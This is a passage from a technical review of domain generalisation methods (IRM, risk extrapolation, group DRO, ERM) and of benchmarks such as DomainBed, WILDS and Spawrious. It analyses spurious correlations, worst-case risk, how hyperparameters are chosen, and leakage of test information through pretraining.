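The difficulty is computational, because checking the constraint means solving a separate minimisation in each environment every time $\Phi$ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. They first considered the distance between $w$ and each environment's best classifier, but this behaves badly. If $\Phi$ shrinks a spurious feature towards zero, the best classifier compensates with an ever larger weight, so the distance grows right up to the point where the feature disappears and then suddenly drops to zero. The gradient of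 the risk with respect to $w$ has no such jump. They also fix $w$ at the number 1, since otherwise the network could shrink the penalty by scaling down $\Phi$ and scaling up $w$. The result is the practical version, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}} \Big[R_e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

The representation $\Phi$ is now the whole predictor. The penalty measures whether multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the risk in an environment.

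With the squared loss and a predictor that outputs $b$ times the colour cue, the gradient in the penalty is $b^2 - b(2p-1)$. At $b = 0.7$, the best value for the pooled data, the gradient is −0.07 when $p = 0.9$ and +0.07 when $p = 0.8$, so larger predictions would lower the risk in the first environment and smaller ones would lower it in the second. Only $b = 0$ makes the gradient zero in both. Predicting 0.5 times the shape cue also makes it zero in both.

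The objective is lower for the shape predictor than for this colour predictor only if the coefficient $\lambda$ is above about 24. This is because the training losses add up to 0.51 for the colour predictor and 0.75 for the shape predictor, while the colour predictor's squared gradients add up to only 0.0098. Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose $\lambda$. They also report that IRM's settings in the original experiment were chosen partly by accuracy in the test environment, which a developer would not have.

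### When the penalty accepts the wrong predictor

The penalty checks one number per environment, so errors of opposite kinds can cancel. Kamath and colleagues give an example using the two cues, with shape right 90% of the time and colour right 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments. They compare the exact IRM solution with what IRMv1 approaches as $\lambda$ grows, using the squared loss:

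| Predictor | Output when both cues are +1 | Output when only shape is +1 | Training losses | Loss at $p$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Limit of IRMv1 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

The last predictor gives colour a weight of 0.33, more than ERM's 0.25. It is a little too confident when the cues agree and not confident enough when they disagree. Multiplying all its outputs by the same number can't correct both errors, so the gradient is zero and the penalty does not detect the reliance on colour. This holds at every value of $p$, so checking more environments does not reveal the problem. The limit of IRMv1 stays the same however many training environments are added, as long as colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in each of them.

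In this example, all three predictors choose the label that shape indicates, so each has an error rate of 10% and they differ only in confidence. The counterexample shows that the penalty can increase reliance on a spurious feature. It doesn't undermine the ColoredMNIST result, though, because with the original probabilities (shape right 75% of the time, colour 90% and 80%), the limit of IRMv1 is the correct shape-only predictor.

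Kamath and colleagues trained 100 networks each with IRMv1 and ERM, using random settings. On ColoredMNIST, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM, but the network with the best training objective did worse than always predicting zero. On a version with the probabilities from the counterexample, the two methods had about the same test loss.

Finite samples cause a separate problem for the exact constraint. Shape might predict the label correctly 75.5% of the time in one environment's sample and 74.5% in another's, just by chance. No useful predictor is then optimal in every sample. When Kamath and colleagues simulated this with three environments, only the predictor that always outputs zero satisfied the constraint that IRMv1 approximates. A moderate $\lambda$ allows such small differences, but a very large one does not.

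Even the exact IRM solution with unlimited data can be the wrong one, because IRM chooses the invariant predictor with the lowest total risk in training, which may not have the lowest worst-case risk. In another of their examples, two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ take the values −1, 0 and 1. Each alone has a stable relation to the label, with best predictions $0.3x_1$ and $0.3x_2$, but no representation that uses both is invariant. $x_2$ is uninformative when it is zero, and the environments differ in how often that happens. If it is rarely zero in training, its loss there is below the 0.47 of $x_1$, so IRM chooses $x_2$. In other environments $x_2$ is almost always zero and its loss approaches 0.50, so $x_1$ has the lower worst-case risk.

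### Risk extrapolation

Krueger and colleagues keep the maximum and enlarge the set instead. They allow combinations of the training risks with negative weights, down to a limit $\lambda_{\min}$. For $m$ training environments, the worst combination puts the lowest allowed weight on every environment except the one with the highest risk, which gives

$$(1-m\lambda_{\min})\,\max_e R_e(f)\ +\ \lambda_{\min}\sum_e R_e(f)$$

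With $\lambda_{\min}=0$ this is the ordinary maximum. In the two-cue problem, weights of −7 and 8 combine the two training environments into the test environment, so we set $\lambda_{\min}=-7$. The colour-only rule, with errors of 0.10 and 0.20, then scores 15 × 0.20 − 7 × 0.30 = 0.90, which is its error in the test environment. The shape-only rule scores 0.25. Any $\lambda_{\min}$ below −0.5 is enough to favour the shape-only rule, because the combinations then include environments where $p$ is below 0.75.

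The colour-only rule does worse here because its two errors differ, and extrapolation magnifies the difference. A simpler version, which Krueger and colleagues found more stable and more effective, penalises the variance of the risks directly:

$$\sum_e R_e(f)\ +\ \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f),\dots,R_m(f)\big)$$

Both versions can raise the training risk. Moving from colour to shape makes the two errors equal but increases the error in the easier environment from 0.10 to 0.25. On ColoredMNIST, the variance version reached a test accuracy of 68.7% and the version with negative weights 66.1%, compared with IRM's 66.9%. Krueger and colleagues reused the settings from the IRM experiment, so their results also benefit from tuning that used the test environment.

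They also changed ColoredMNIST so that the mix of classes, digits or shades differed between the training environments. The variance version beat IRM in every case, even after a search over 340 settings for IRM. At small values of the parameter that controls the mix, no setting of IRM did better than chance. Risk extrapolation did better than chance in 2.0% to 23.7% of trials, depending on what was changed, so a developer without test data would still have had trouble finding a setting that worked.

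Equal risks are a poor sign of stability when some environments are harder than others. Suppose one site's camera takes blurry pictures, so that shape is right 75% of the time there and 95% at another site, while colour happens to be right 80% of the time at both. The colour-only rule then has equal errors, unlike the shape-only rule. With $\beta$ above 10, the variance version favours the colour-only rule, however accurate colour is at a third site. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. On linear regression tasks where the noise differed between environments, their method performed poorly and IRM succeeded.

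Under stricter assumptions, equal risks across environments are enough to identify causes. Krueger and colleagues prove this for a linear model under three conditions: the inputs include every cause of the target, the environments do not change the target's own equation or its noise, and each input is set to three different values in turn. Only the predictor with the causal weights then has the same squared error in every environment. The third condition is hard to meet in a dataset with thousands of inputs, because each input needs three interventions.

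### How many environments are enough?

In linear problems, the guarantee for IRM requires a number of environments that grows with the number of input dimensions. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance over the training environments extends to all environments if there are at least $d-r+d/r$ sufficiently different ones, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $r$ is the number of independent directions that the representation keeps. For $d=100$ and $r=10$, this means 100 environments. They call the theorem pessimistic and report that two environments were often enough in their experiments.

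Rosenfeld and colleagues find exactly how many training environments IRM needs in their Gaussian model, even when each provides unlimited data. Let $E$ be the number of training environments and $d_e$ the number of spurious feature dimensions. If the input is a linear function of the features, the optimal invariant predictor solves the IRM problem exactly when $E>d_e$, apart from degenerate cases. When $E\le d_e$, a predictor that uses spurious features also satisfies the IRM constraint and has a lower training risk.

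Two spurious features and two environments are enough to see how this happens. Suppose colour and background are both numbers with a variance of 1, and their means for positive examples are as follows, with the signs reversed for negative ones:

| Environment | Colour | Background | Colour plus background |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Second training environment | 1 | 2 | 3 |
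| Possible third environment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Test environment | −2 | −2 | −4 |

Neither feature is stable, but their sum has the same relation to the label in both training environments. A predictor based on the sum satisfies the IRM constraint and is wrong 1.7% of the time in training. If the mean of the shape feature is one standard deviation from zero, the best shape-only predictor is wrong 16% of the time, so IRM does not favour it. In the test environment, the predictor based on the sum is wrong 99.8% of the time. Adding the third environment would rule out every combination of the two features, including the sum. A combination of $d_e$ features has $d_e$ coefficients, and each environment removes one degree of freedom.

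The two-cue problem needs only two environments, whatever their values of $p$. Kamath and colleagues extend this to other problems with finitely many possible inputs and labels. Almost any two environments identify everything that is invariant, provided the probabilities are an analytic function of the environment. The values of such a function on any small region determine it everywhere. Continuity alone is not enough, because a continuous function may change direction outside the region seen in training. This result is compatible with the linear threshold because there are only finitely many ways to group finitely many inputs into a representation, so an unstable representation could match across environments only by coincidence. With continuous features, by contrast, the learner can tune the coefficients until it finds a match.

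For non-linear problems, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that having many training environments is not enough. They construct a predictor that matches the optimal invariant predictor near the training data and ERM everywhere else. With 100 spurious dimensions and one choice of radius for "near", it differs from the invariant predictor on at most 4 in a million training inputs, so its IRMv1 penalty is tiny. But in an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like ERM on nearly every input. If the spurious correlations are also strongly reversed there, its error is close to 100%.

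The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and fits the objective well, but not that gradient descent would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the predictor depends on environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can memorise which environment an input came from. But high-dimensional data from different hospitals or cameras may well overlap this little, as the large diversity shifts measured on Camelyon17 and Terra Incognita suggest.

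### Classifiers that fit the training data perfectly

Wald and colleagues prove that memorisation by itself can prevent a classifier from being robust. In their family of environments, with a core signal $\mu_c$ and a spurious signal $\mu_s$ of varying strength $\theta$, they consider linear classifiers with many more dimensions than training examples. For suitable signal strengths and dimensions, the following statements each hold with a probability of at least 99%:

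- A two-stage algorithm learns a classifier whose worst-case error over all $\theta$ is as small as desired.
- Some classifier fits every training example with a clear margin.
- Any learning rule that always produces such a fit has a worst-case error of at least 50%.

A classifier with weight vector $w$ scores an input by its inner product with $w$. The error at $\theta$ depends on $\langle w,\mu_c\rangle+\theta\langle w,\mu_s\rangle$, so at $\theta=-1$ it is at least 50% if $w$ aligns with the spurious signal at least as strongly as with the core one. In very high dimensions, a learner gets all its useful information about the two signals from the training examples, so its classifier is effectively a weighted sum of them. To fit every example with a margin, the classifier must give substantial weight to the examples from the first environment, which carry the spurious signal at full strength.

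The core signal would also classify the training data perfectly, so a robust classifier with a perfect fit exists. However, the data do not contain enough information to distinguish it from the other classifiers that fit perfectly.

The two-stage algorithm avoids the problem by imposing invariance when few parameters are left to fit. It first learns one classifier per environment from half of the data. It then uses the other half to choose only the two weights for combining these classifiers, and requires the combination to give positive examples the same average score in both environments.

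The values $p$ = 0.9 and $p$ = 0.8 correspond to strengths of 0.8 and 0.6, so the first-stage classifiers are roughly $\mu_c+0.8\mu_s$ and $\mu_c+0.6\mu_s$, plus noise. Subtracting three quarters of the first from the second cancels the spurious signal and leaves $0.25\mu_c$, but the noise remains. If the noise is independent and equally large in both classifiers, the signal-to-noise ratio is one fifth of that in a single classifier. Environments that differ only slightly therefore require much more data, even when they identify the stable feature in principle.

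Wald and colleagues simulated the setting with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from another. IRMv1, group DRO, the variance version of risk extrapolation and two other methods all improved on ERM in low dimensions. As the dimension grew, these methods began to fit the training data perfectly and lost their advantage, while the two-stage method stayed robust. On Waterbirds, a penalty meant to equalise the miss rates on the two backgrounds stopped working once the classifier had about 1,000 features. Within the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the gap by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

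The theorem covers linear classifiers under conditions that favour the failure, so it doesn't imply that every large network trained to convergence is useless. Group DRO scored 76.9% on Waterbirds with such a network. But the theorem and the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues both indicate that a robustness objective has little influence on a model that already fits all its training data.

### Learning without environment labels

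Often the data come from a single environment, or nobody recorded which environment each example came from. Puli and colleagues proved that no algorithm can then succeed for every nuisance-varying family, so a developer has to add some other knowledge. The methods they review differ in what knowledge the developer adds.

The most direct approach uses labels for the nuisance. The developer can weight each example by $p(y)/p_{tr}(y\mid z)$, the overall frequency of its label divided by the label's frequency given the nuisance $z$. In the pooled two-cue data, where colour matches the label 85% of the time, examples that match get a weight of 0.5/0.85 ≈ 0.59 and the others get 0.5/0.15 ≈ 3.33. After weighting, colour matches the label half the time, so ERM produces a classifier that uses shape.

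"Just Train Twice" tries to do without these labels. It trains a classifier by ERM, finds the training examples that this classifier gets wrong, and trains a second classifier with more weight on them. This amounts to inferring two environments from the first classifier's mistakes, and it assumes that the first classifier relied on the nuisance. The assumption is correct in the pooled two-cue data, where the ERM classifier relies on colour and misclassifies the examples in which colour indicates the wrong class. Giving those examples a weight of about 5.7 makes colour uninformative.

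The same procedure can also remove the stable feature. Suppose shape is right 90% of the time and colour 77.5%, as in the pooled data of the counterexample to IRMv1. ERM follows shape, so its mistakes are the examples where shape is wrong. Once these have more than about 2.6 times the weight of the others, shape is less reliable than colour in the weighted data, and the second classifier follows colour. The developer could not detect this from the inputs and labels. Puli and colleagues call such heuristics fragile and note that the method needs group labels anyway to tune its settings.

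Their own proposal uses knowledge of the stable features to corrupt each input in a way that destroys them. Shuffling patches of an image, for example, breaks up an animal's outline but leaves the colours of the background. For text, they shuffle short runs of words or hide one sentence of a pair. Any classifier that still predicts the label from the corrupted input must be relying on nuisances, so its predictions can replace nuisance labels in the weights. In tests on Waterbirds, sentence pairs and chest X-rays, methods that used these corruptions did better than ERM, and several performed about as well as the same methods with nuisance labels.

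The choice of corruption relies on an assumption about which features are stable. For example, shuffling patches would be wrong for a task where texture identifies the class and outline is the nuisance.

### When the data do not determine the worst case

If a developer cannot say how far the environments may differ from those in training, a classifier's worst-case risk has no single value, but the developer can still compare the consequences of different choices. Suppose $p$ was 0.9 and 0.8 in training and can fall to some unknown minimum, while shape stays right 75% of the time. The best possible worst-case error is 0.20 if the minimum is 0.8, and 0.25 if it is 0.75 or lower. The shape-only rule always has an error of 0.25, so it is never more than 0.05 worse than the best rule for the true set of environments. The colour-only rule can be 0.75 worse, because its error reaches 1 if the minimum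 is zero. A developer with no idea of the minimum therefore has a good reason to choose shape, even though it may not be the optimally robust classifier.

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* does this kind of calculation with a causal diagram, which shows how the variables affect one another and which mechanisms may change in the target environment. On coloured digits, the worst-case risk was about 0.95 for ERM, 0.90 for group DRO, 0.65 for IRM and 0.25 for the diagram-based method. The last of these equals the error of the shape-only rule in the two-cue problem.

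The comparison is somewhat uneven because the other methods do not use a diagram. The diagram specifies that colour, unlike shape, may change without limit, which the training environments could not show. If the diagram wrongly restricted colour to the range seen in training, the method would calculate a worst-case error of 0.20 for the colour-only rule in the two-cue problem and recommend that rule.

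## How do domain generalisation benchmarks measure robustness?

Researchers test classifiers in a few environments and report either the average accuracy or the accuracy in the worst one. No benchmark can measure worst-case risk over all environments, because nobody has data from all of them. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) define the goal as the lowest worst-case risk over all possible environments, but say that in practice researchers measure the risk in some unseen test environment.

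### Averages, worst environments and worst groups

The most common procedure is leave-one-environment-out testing. The researcher trains a classifier on all environments except one, measures its accuracy on the one left out, and repeats this for each environment. The main reported score is usually the average of these accuracies.

Ranking models by average accuracy can give the opposite order from ranking them by worst-case risk. A model with accuracies of 90%, 90% and 40% in three environments has a higher average (73.3%) than one that scores 72% in all three, but its worst error is 60% rather than 28%. The same problem can arise during training with ERM, which minimises average error. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) compares a classifier with an error of 0.3 in every environment to one with no errors in half of them and an error of 0.5 in the rest. ERM selects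 the second because its average error is only 0.25.

Such reversals also occur in published results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested classifiers at four camera-trap sites from the Terra Incognita collection, hiding one site at a time. One of their methods, Mixup, trains on blends of images from different environments:

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy at the worst site |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 48.9% | 35.2% |
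| ERM | 47.2% | 37.6% |
| Group DRO | 47.0% | 40.1% |

Ranking the three methods by performance at their worst site exactly reverses their ranking by average performance. The standard errors at single sites range from 0.6 to 1.8 points, so chance may explain some of the differences, but the averages alone don't show that group DRO had the best worst-site result.

In a more extreme case, ColoredMNIST, ERM's average accuracy of 52.0% combines accuracies of 72.7%, 73.2% and 10.0% in different environments. Tossing a coin would have an expected accuracy of 50% in every environment, so its average would be slightly lower than ERM's but its worst-case accuracy would be 40 percentage points higher.

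The two-cue example explains these three numbers. If the hidden environment has $p$ = 0.9 or $p$ = 0.8, the training data include the reversed environment, and colour matches the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled examples. ERM then learns a classifier that uses shape. If the reversed environment is hidden, ERM learns one that uses colour, as before. The three accuracies therefore belong to three different classifiers. Leave-one-environment-out testing evaluates the training method rather than worst-case risk, which is defined for a single classifier.

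For a single classifier $f$ tested in a set of environments $T$ that is part of the full set $\mathcal{E}$, the quantities have a fixed order:

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{e\in T}R_e(f)\ \le\ \max_{e\in T}R_e(f)\ \le\ \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}}R_e(f)$$

Apart from sampling error, the error in the worst tested environment is thus only a lower bound on worst-case risk, and comparing classifiers by this bound can also mislead. Suppose a benchmark's only test environment has $p$ = 0.77. The colour-only rule has an error of 0.23 there and the shape-only rule 0.25, so the colour-only rule looks safer. If the classifier may also be used in an environment with $p$ = 0.1, the colour-only rule's worst-case error is at least 0.90.

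The bound becomes exact if every environment in $\mathcal{E}$ is a mixture of the tested ones. This is the reasoning behind *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, call a change in the proportions of known groups a *subpopulation shift*. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy that any such shift can produce, but it doesn't account for groups missing from the test data.

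### What four benchmarks contain

DomainBed, WILDS, Waterbirds and Spawrious differ in both the shifts they contain and the metrics researchers use with them:

| Benchmark | Environments | What changes between them | Main metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainBed | Three to six in each of seven image datasets | The relation of colour to label in ColoredMNIST; rotation, visual style, photo collection or camera site in the others | Accuracy in the hidden environment, averaged over all choices of it |
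| WILDS | From 5 hospitals to 120,084 molecular structures, in ten datasets | Hospital, camera, country, year, user and others | Average, worst-group, worst-region or 10th-percentile performance, depending on the dataset |
| Waterbirds | Four groups: two kinds of bird on two kinds of background | The proportions of the groups | Worst-group accuracy |
| Spawrious | Two for training and one for testing, in each of six versions | Which backgrounds go with which dog breeds | Accuracy in the test environment |

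Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a software testbed, in 2020 so that researchers could compare training methods under equal conditions. ColoredMNIST was its only dataset built around a changing relation between a feature and the label. In the others, they point out, the environment changes how the images look but probably carries no information about how images map to labels. For example, a classifier for the PACS dataset may have to recognise sketches after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons. They doubt that anyone should expect this of a network, since a developer who needed to classify cartoons could collect and label some.

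*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles datasets whose shifts arise in actual use. Its authors chose a metric to suit each application, so only some of the ten scores measure worst-case performance. For tissue slides, they report average accuracy at a hospital that supplied no training data. For satellite images, they train on images from before 2013, test on images from 2016 onwards, and report accuracy in the worst of five world regions. For product reviews, they compute accuracy for each user and report the 10th percentile.

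A percentile is less strict than a minimum, but it is also less sensitive to noise. If a classifier's true accuracy for a user is 80%, its accuracy measured on 50 reviews has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. Among hundreds of such users, the lowest measured accuracy would mostly reflect sampling error.

Koh and colleagues also discuss how to tell whether a shift caused a fall in accuracy. A classifier trained on European wheat fields may do badly on North American ones because the fields differ, or because the plants there stand closer together and are harder for any classifier to count. Where they have enough data, they train a second classifier that also sees data from the test environments, and evaluate both on the same test images. On the wheat images, the second classifier scored 63.3% and the first 49.6%. This comparison is closer to regret than to risk, because it measures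 each result against what training on data from the test environments could achieve. They kept only datasets with a large drop, so WILDS can't be used to estimate how often real shifts do damage.

Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, contains no new environments at test time. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) list this among its limitations, along with the fact that it has only two classes. They also consider the dataset close to solved because group DRO achieves high worst-group accuracy on it.

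Their own benchmark consists of 152,064 artificial photographs of four dog breeds against six backgrounds, made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. In the "one-to-one" versions, each breed has its own usual background, which appears in 97% of its pictures in one training environment and 87% in the other. All breeds share one background in the remaining pictures. In the easiest version, bulldogs usually stand in a desert and labradors on dirt in training. At test time every bulldog is on dirt and every labrador in a desert, so a classifier that used only the usual backgrounds would get every picture wrong.

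The "many-to-many" versions link pairs of breeds to pairs of backgrounds, and the two pairs of breeds swap backgrounds at test time. In one version, bulldogs appear only on dirt in one training environment and only in the jungle in the other, while dachshunds do the opposite. Background then can't separate bulldogs from dachshunds in the pooled data, but it perfectly separates both from labradors and corgis, which appear on snow and beaches. Reversing the relation between breed and background at test time makes Spawrious a severe test of reliance on backgrounds. But the one-to-one versions have several possible reversals, and Lynch and colleagues test only one, so scores on those versions give only a lower bound on the worst-case error.

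### Do specialised methods beat ERM?

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM with eight specialised methods, including IRM and group DRO. They tried 20 random settings of each method for every dataset and hidden environment, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. When they chose settings using data from the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy over the seven datasets and group DRO averaged 65.5%. The best method, CORAL, which makes the means and covariances of a network's features similar across environments, averaged 67.2%. Whichever way they chose settings, no method improved on ERM's average by more than one point.

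Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM also beat the best published results they had found on four standard datasets, including PACS (85.7% against 84.5%). They attribute this to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops and colour shifts) and careful tuning. Earlier papers had often compared new methods with a weak version of ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that other methods might also gain from the same improvements.

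The DomainBed comparison is weaker evidence about spurious features than its size suggests. Only one of its seven datasets reverses a correlation, and the score is an average. Every method scores about 98% on Rotated MNIST, so matching empirical risk minimisation (ERM) there is not evidence about worst-case risk.

Koh and colleagues obtained similar results on more realistic data. The table gives some of their results in percent, where F1 is a score that combines missed animals with false alarms and counts every species equally:

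| Dataset | Metric | ERM, in-distribution | ERM, test | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps | F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| Tissue slides | Average accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Satellite images | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 | 30.8 |
| Product reviews | 10th-percentile accuracy | 71.9 | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| Online comments | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |

For the reviews and the comments, the in-distribution column gives the average over users or groups. Group DRO helped only on the online comments, where the task is to detect toxic language and the groups depend on which demographic identities a comment mentions. All these groups appear in the training data, which is the situation group DRO was designed for. In the other datasets, group DRO had to work in unseen hospitals, sites or years. IRM and CORAL also improved on ERM for the comments, but Koh and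 colleagues attribute this to their code sampling the minority group more often.

#### The clinical study

If specialised methods have an advantage, it should appear when the spurious correlation is strong. Zhang and colleagues tested this by predicting whether patients would die in hospital, using intensive-care records from 30,680 patients in the United States. They trained on three regions and tested on the South. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died gets a higher risk score than one who survived, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

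On the unmodified records, ERM scored 0.879 and no method did better. But ERM did as well in the South as a model trained on southern patients, so the South was a weak test of robustness. Chest X-rays from a hospital outside the United States were a harder test. ERM's AUROC on eight diagnoses was 0.862, compared with 0.894 for a model trained at that hospital. Again, no specialised method consistently beat ERM.

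They then added an artificial feature to the intensive-care records, a copy of the label with some of the values flipped. It plays the same part as the colour cue. In the test region it always matched the label 10% of the time, while its reliability in the three training regions varied:

| How often the feature matched the label in training | ERM | Best of seven specialised methods |
|---|---|---|
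| 100%, 90% and 80% | 0.305 | 0.400 |
| 80%, 70% and 60% | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| 60%, 50% and 40% | 0.865 | 0.872 |

The best specialised method clearly improved on ERM only in the top row, where ERM relied so heavily on the feature that it did worse than guessing. Even there, the specialised method also did worse than guessing, and scored far below the 0.879 that ERM reached without the feature. Picking the best of seven methods after seeing the test results also exaggerates the gain. In another experiment, where the researchers added label-dependent noise to the patients' weight, every method scored between 0.19 and 0.23 under the strongest correlation. Extreme correlations left room to improve on ERM but did not ensure that the specialised methods would do so.

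Results on Spawrious are more favourable to alternatives to ERM. With a ResNet-50 network, average accuracy over the six versions was 70.2% for ERM, 72.6% for group DRO and 77.5% for CORAL. Lynch and colleagues see this as evidence against the view that all methods perform about equally. The ranking depends on the network, though. MMD-AAE, which like CORAL aligns features across environments, was the best method with the smaller ResNet-18, nearly 9 points above ERM, but did no better than ERM with ResNet-50.

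#### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

ERM remains a difficult baseline to beat. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compares training objectives for recognising activities from phone sensors. No objective significantly outperformed ERM overall in either of its two test settings, and several did significantly worse in one of them. ERM++, a refined version of ERM, came closest, with a non-significant gain of 0.8 points. Effects varied with the network, so a developer might still find a combination of objective and network that helps.

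Researchers still report gains on the older image datasets. *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports beating the previous best results by 0.7 points on PACS and 1.8 points on Terra Incognita. Gains of this size are hard to interpret when the earlier results come from papers with different tuning. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (October 2026) therefore runs DomainBed's unmodified version of ERM under its own protocol instead of copying published numbers. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) examines the same question for models that combine several kinds of input, citing the DomainBed result as motivation.

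The 2020 finding is therefore still a valid warning about average accuracy on these benchmarks, but it is not evidence that ERM minimises worst-case risk.

### Choosing settings without seeing the answer

Every training method has settings, such as the learning rate or the strength of IRM's penalty, and the researcher has to choose them using some data. In ordinary machine learning, this is a *validation set* from the same distribution as the test data, but in domain generalisation no such data should be available. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, and they compare three rules.

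The simplest way to choose a method's settings is to set aside part of the data from each training environment and pick the settings with the highest accuracy on it. This favours any spurious feature that works in training, such as the colour cue. On Spawrious, every method scored 98–99% on new data from the training distribution, so these scores barely distinguished the methods.

Another way to choose settings is to hold out each training environment in turn, average the accuracies on the held-out environments, and retrain on all training environments with the settings that score best. This favours classifiers that carry over to a new environment, but it needs enough training environments. With only $p$ = 0.9 and $p$ = 0.8, it still selects the colour-only classifier, because colour predicts the label well in both.

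On ColoredMNIST, the selection rule lowered ERM's average accuracy from 52.0% to 34.2%, probably because each trial trained on a single environment. When the reversed environment was among those available for training, a network that learned to classify by colour in one environment was wrong about 80–90% of the time in the other. A network that learned almost nothing was right half the time, so the selection rule would select settings that prevent learning. Consistent with this, ERM's final accuracy in these cases was about 46%, compared with about 73% under the simpler selection rule.

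The remaining option is to choose settings by accuracy on data from the test environment, which researchers call *oracle* selection. In the reversed environment of ColoredMNIST, this raised ERM's accuracy from 10.0% to 30.0% and IRM's from 10.1% to 65.2%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark. They limited it to 20 queries per method, one for each setting, because researchers with unlimited access could train on the test environment.

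Some researchers still use oracle selection, as in *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025). *Moment Alignment* (2025) reports results under both oracle selection and selection on training environments, but calls oracle selection more realistic because few practitioners would deploy a model without checking it on at least a little data from where it will be used. This reasoning fits a hospital that buys a diagnostic system and can label some of its own scans first. It does not apply to environments that nobody has sampled, which worst-case risk over a larger set is meant to cover.

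A compromise is to validate on an environment that belongs to neither the training nor the test data. Koh and colleagues do this in WILDS, where the camera-trap data, for instance, have separate sites for training, validation and testing. In the clinical study, Zhang and colleagues used a validation environment where the artificial feature matched the label half the time and so carried no information, as in the two-cue environment with $p$ = 0.5. Choosing ERM's settings in that environment raised its AUROC in the test region from 0.305 to 0.678. When the settings were chosen on the training regions, the best specialised method gained only 0.095 over ERM. But Zhang and colleagues designed the validation environment to lie between training and test, and a developer who does not know which correlation will fail cannot count on having one like it.

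#### Testing one model in several environments

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that information about the test environment can leak even under DomainBed's rules. A researcher who has seen test results can narrow the range of settings before the official search begins. The usual protocol also allows different settings for each test environment, although a deployed model has to use the same settings everywhere.

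One proposal is to test each trained model in several environments at once, because it is harder to tune a single model to all of them. The leak of test information through oracle selection is measured as the accuracy under oracle selection minus the accuracy under ordinary selection. On two large image datasets, DomainNet and NICO++, moving from one test environment to three reduced this difference by 35% to 79%. With one test environment, the difference was at most 1.26 points, compared with 20 points for ERM and 55 for IRM in the reversed ColoredMNIST environment. How much oracle selection distorts a comparison therefore depends heavily on the dataset.

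This proposal also helps measure worst-case risk, because it yields several test accuracies for the same classifier. The error rate corresponding to the lowest accuracy is a valid lower bound on that classifier's worst-case error.

Another way to limit tuning is to use the same settings across datasets. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) chooses its two main settings on PACS and keeps them for every other dataset and network, citing concerns that extensive tuning biases these benchmarks.

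### What counts as unseen after pretraining?

Almost all these experiments start from a network already trained on another dataset, usually ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If the hidden environment consists of photographs of similar objects, it is only partly unseen. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes this as an information leak, because using a pretrained model indirectly uses all the data it was trained on.

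Yu and colleagues looked for signs of the leak by comparing two ways of training with ERM. *Linear probing* changes only the last layer and keeps the pretrained features. *Fine-tuning* changes the whole network, so it makes more use of the training environments. If learning from those environments is what produces good results, fine-tuning should do better:

| Test environments | Pretraining on ImageNet | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
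|---|---|---|---|
| PACS sketches | With labels | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| PACS photographs | With labels | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| Office-Home, average of four styles | With labels | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| Office-Home, average of four styles | Without labels | 43.4% | 57.3% |

Fine-tuning helped greatly on sketches, which look least like ImageNet, but not on photographs. On Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects, making little use of the training environments gave slightly better results. A method could therefore rise in the rankings just by preserving the pretrained features. Yu and colleagues recommend training from scratch or starting from a *self-supervised* network, which has learned from images without labels. When they re-evaluated ten methods this way, the rankings changed.

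The evidence for leakage is indirect. Fine-tuning on a few thousand images may damage features that are useful in every environment, which would also make linear probing look better. The self-supervised network in the last row has also seen ImageNet's photographs, so removing the labels reduces the overlap with the test environments but doesn't eliminate it. Removing them also lowers accuracy after fine-tuning from 65.5% to 57.3%, a loss few developers would accept in a product.

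Training on web data makes it harder to test a model on an unseen environment. CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text from the web, has probably seen sketches, clip art and paintings of most everyday objects, so hiding the sketches in PACS no longer makes them unseen. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that such leakage often compromises the evaluation of these models. It proposes harder tests on a range of datasets, which it scores by how far out of distribution they are.

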